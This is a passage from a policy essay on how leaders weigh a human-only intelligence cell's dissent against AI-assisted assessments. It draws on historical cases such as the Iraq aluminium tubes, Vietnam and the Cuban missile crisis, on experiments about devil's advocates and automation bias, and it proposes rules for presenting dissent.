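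This dissent had most of the qualities an AI-free cell should aim for. It was specific, it rested on specialists' judgement, and engineers could test it by measuring a tube. The agencies printed it in the classified estimate, which Congress received, and according to later press reports even the one-page summary for President Bush mentioned the disagreement over the tubes. The public version acknowledged that some specialists disagreed, but it didn't identify them as the government's own centrifuge experts.

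The dissenting bureau worked for Colin Powell, the secretary of state. In February 2003 he told the United Nations that there was some controversy about the tubes, but still presented them as evidence against Iraq. A month later, less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

One reason the dissent failed is that it covered only part of the case for war. The bureau largely went along with the other agencies on chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was probably restarting its nuclear programme, though on other evidence. An official who accepted the dissent about the tubes could therefore still favour an invasion. The administration was also far along in its preparations, and a precise, checkable objection doesn't make a leader want to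 find out who is right.

In the launcher example, the disputed verb matters more than the tubes did, because the conclusion that the launchers are on exercise depends entirely on it. A human-only cell should probably tell the president how much of the main assessment would still hold if the cell's objection were correct.

### Central Command in 2013

US Central Command's red team objected to the assumptions about Afghan forces and Bashar al-Assad, but most of its objections did not get past the planners. Gerber also watched commanders struggle with uncomfortable analysis that they recognised as valid. Commanders received the red team's findings as optional briefings, so they could agree with a finding without having to make a decision.

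Planners probably can't write a new plan for every assumption a red team doubts. But the two assumptions here were central to the plans, and the planners could have kept them while writing down what they expected to see, and by when, if Assad was about to fall. Gerber suggests using forecasts in this way, so that a change in the forecast prompts a review of the assumption. Assad's survival for another year would then have prompted a review, even if nobody had won the argument in 2013.

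### When dissent changed the decision

The clearest success, which also involved Ball, came during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. On the first day, President Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites. Several advisers argued against it. Two days later Ball told the group that a strike without warning would be like Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, pressed the same point. By the end of the week the president had chosen a blockade.

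Moral argument was only one reason Kennedy decided against an air strike in 1962. Air Force commanders also couldn't promise that a strike would destroy every missile, which would have made bombing less attractive even to a president with no moral objection to it. The dissenters were senior officials arguing about policy, whereas analysts in a human-only cell would mostly argue about what an adversary intends and would be unlikely to attend the deliberations all week.

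Still, the contrast with Vietnam is useful because Ball dissented in both cases. In 1962 the opponents of an air strike could offer a blockade, which was forceful and left the strike available for later. In 1965 Ball could offer only withdrawal, which Johnson would have had to defend as a defeat. Analysts aren't supposed to recommend policy, but they can point out small steps that make sense whichever assessment is right. In the launcher case, the cell could suggest having a second linguist replay the recording and moving a satellite pass forward by three hours. The president could agree to both without deciding that the other three papers are wrong.

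### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

Johnson's label for Ball may have done more harm than it seemed to. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether people respond differently to an objection when they know someone was asked to make it. She describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script what each participant read from the others. All the participants preferred a low award. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high award as his or her own opinion. In others, the same member gave the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts.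 Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would solve the problem. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In one version nobody knew the advocate's real opinion, in another they knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, and in a third they knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. None of the three led people to suggest more or better solutions afterwards, but sincere dissent in identical words did. The advocate who believed the position differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue it, and this was enough to remove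 the benefit. Ball was in roughly this situation once Johnson had given him the title of devil's advocate.

Another experiment studied 201 employees and managers, who are more like the officials who would read a dissent. It put them into groups of three and measured how much each group sought information that supported its preferred option. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start did this less than groups that used a devil's advocate.

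Devil's advocates may still be better than no dissent. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counter-plan, though they took longer. Both methods were staged dissent, so the result doesn't conflict with Nemeth's.

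All of this favours an AI-free cell over a red cell with orders to disagree. However, the participants in Nemeth's experiments weren't risking their careers or deciding on a war. She also measured how people thought and what solutions they came up with, not whether they changed a decision. Johnson may well have thought harder because of Ball, but he still sent the troops.

### How people weigh advice from a machine

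A human-only dissent would also have to compete with whatever authority leaders give to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at drawings of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst was described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in training, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random.

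People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. They followed a human adviser slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was thoroughly trained, but followed the AI more when the adviser was still in training. With other factors held constant, the chance that someone would switch after AI advice was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those who knew most. The people most easily swayed were therefore those who knew a little about AI, which probably describes many senior officials. But switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

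*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education performed on the same task. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference.

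This is encouraging because it suggests that officers trained to use AI would not automatically side with the machine. But the comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Members of the public also got only 52 per cent of the practice questions right, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the public, but this figure is probably inflated. If accurate, it would mean that officers distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis uses 516. It therefore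 seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

People deferred much more in a simulated missile warning. For an undergraduate thesis, 113 people worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They had under two minutes for each and saw 25 warning indicators. Some also saw an AI's risk assessment based on them. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

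| What participants had | Share who launched a first strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable in the earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made an obvious mistake in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to only 3, 11 and 4 people, and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so people may have deferred to any confident adviser. The last row is still the most useful result for a human-only cell, because one visible failure was enough to make people look at the evidence again. A president who has watched the agency's model mistranslate an order in an exercise might take the linguist more seriously in a crisis.

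Evidence on senior officers mostly concerns attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 how far they would trust various hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Greater precision and outside regulation also raised trust. Officers who feel this way would probably be wary of a report written entirely by a machine. They might be much less wary of an AI-assisted paper with a respected analyst's name on it, which is the kind a human-only cell would usually contradict.

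The AI-assisted paper may also be more persuasive. In a British experiment published in 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with chatbots. The models changed more minds when they included many factual claims, and adjustments that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An intelligence paper has editors and sourcing rules to prevent this. But an AI-assisted staff can easily find forty facts in an hour to support its conclusion, while the red cell may have one recording. A reader who judges by the number of facts will choose the wrong paper if most of the forty depend on the same translation.

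### What a proper test would look like

Nobody has yet combined these strands, although parts of the design exist. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play a city manager who makes a forecast, sees advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and then revises the forecast. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies people who face a panel of AI advisers. It measures how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong, which is a better measure than how often they switch.

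A war college could test this with officers. Each would receive three AI-assisted papers that agree and a human-only paper that dissents. The dissent would be right in half the cases. The researchers would count how often officers acted on a correct dissent and how often they acted on a wrong one, because a procedure that increases both may do no good. Suppose 30 per cent of officers act on a correct dissent under normal procedures, and a new rule is meant to raise this to 50 per cent. The college would need about 95 officers under each procedure to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible over a year or two. Presidents and cabinet members will never be available in such numbers, so some doubt will remain about whether the results apply to them.

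### Rules for presenting the dissent

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for any particular rule depends on history and on results from other settings.

Delivering both assessments together is the easiest option to defend. Ball's first memorandum took about three months to reach Johnson, and at the meeting in July 1965 everyone began by reading McNamara's paper. A leader who reads the main assessment at 6 a.m. may call two allies before the cell finishes at noon, and then have to take back what he or she told them. If the main paper can't wait, it should include the cell's first paragraph on the same page, even if that paragraph only identifies the disputed verb. The two papers should be about the same length, and someone from each team should be available to answer questions.

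Initially hiding authors' names is a more doubtful idea. It is meant to stop a leader from discounting a paper because it comes from "the dissent people", and Nemeth's results suggest that such labels matter. It would also have kept people from seeing the five endorsements before they read McNamara's argument. But a leader has good reasons to want to know who wrote a paper and how often they have been right. A leader could also easily tell which paper was the human one if it relied on a linguist's own hearing of a recording. Hiding whether AI was involved might achieve little if most officers are as indifferent to this as the cadets were.

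A reasonable blind comparison would take ten minutes. The leader's advisers read the two assessments, labelled only "Paper A" and "Paper B", and each writes down which is more convincing and why. The briefer then reveals who wrote each paper, their methods and their past scores, and the advisers can change their minds. This would at least show whether the argument or its source had persuaded them. In a crisis that allows only minutes, the staff should skip it.

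The third rule is to require a written reason for rejecting the dissent, as Gerber proposes for war plans and Directive 203 already encourages within intelligence papers. It would have obliged William Bundy to answer Ball's arguments or admit that he couldn't. The president shouldn't have to write the reason. An adviser could explain in two sentences what evidence the dissenters got wrong and what new fact would reopen the question. In the launcher case, the adviser might write that two other linguists heard "rehearse", and that the staff will look again if the crews start fuelling.

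Nemeth gives some support to the idea that writing out objections helps. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, must spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong and then defend what they wrote. She thinks this comes close to the effect of a real dissenter. But an adviser in a crisis may have ten minutes rather than days. The adviser could also ask a model to draft the rejection, which would produce a fluent paragraph that nobody had thought through.

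Officials may resist the rule for the same reason McNamara disliked Ball's memorandum. A written rejection can leak, and it looks bad if the dissenters turn out to be right. Some advisers would keep dissent out of the meeting so that they never have to reject it. The cell should therefore send its paper directly to the leader's office, and the duty to reply should start when the paper arrives.

### When the leader prefers the human answer

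A human-only channel can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI-assisted assessment correctly finds that a rival is preparing to attack, but the president badly wants to avoid mobilising. If the human-only cell thinks the rival's launchers are on exercise, the president can accept the cell's assessment and claim to have trusted human judgement over a machine, which few voters would object to.

The damage could be large. In the earlier example, an AI-assisted team is right 95 per cent of the time and a human-only team 70 per cent, with unrelated errors. Out of every 100 questions, the teams disagree on 32 and are both wrong on 1.5.

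| How the leader uses the two papers | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI-assisted paper | 5 |
| Investigates every disagreement and always finds the truth | 1.5 |
| Picks whichever paper is more welcome | 17.5 |

The last row assumes that the welcome paper is correct half the time, so the leader gets 16 of the 32 disagreements wrong. Raising the human team's accuracy to 90 per cent cuts total errors to 7.5, which is still worse than having no second team. The same channel can therefore remove most of the errors or more than triple them, depending on how the leader handles disagreements.

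People sometimes reject correct assessments from machines. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. A leader with a strong preference for one course of action would have an additional reason to ignore a correct system, one the crew didn't have.

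Leaders have also sought second opinions that they would like better. The Pentagon's two-person group of 2001 is the clearest example, though it did not involve AI. The best protection is to take the decision to commission a human-only paper away from the leader. If a president can commission one only after reading an unwelcome AI-assisted assessment, it will tend to arrive when it is most likely to be misused. The cell's fixed list of warning questions also helps, provided that its paper goes out whether or not it agrees with the main assessment.

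The duty to give reasons should apply in both directions, so an adviser who wants to set aside the AI-assisted paper must also identify the evidence it gets wrong. It wouldn't be enough to say that a machine helped write the paper or that the human team disagrees. Each paper should include its team's record on similar questions, including how often that team was right when the two disagreed. If the human team has been right in one disagreement out of nine, the president ought to see that number before choosing the team's answer. That number would also make the team's dissents easier to dismiss, including the correct one, and the only remedy is to check the evidence each time.
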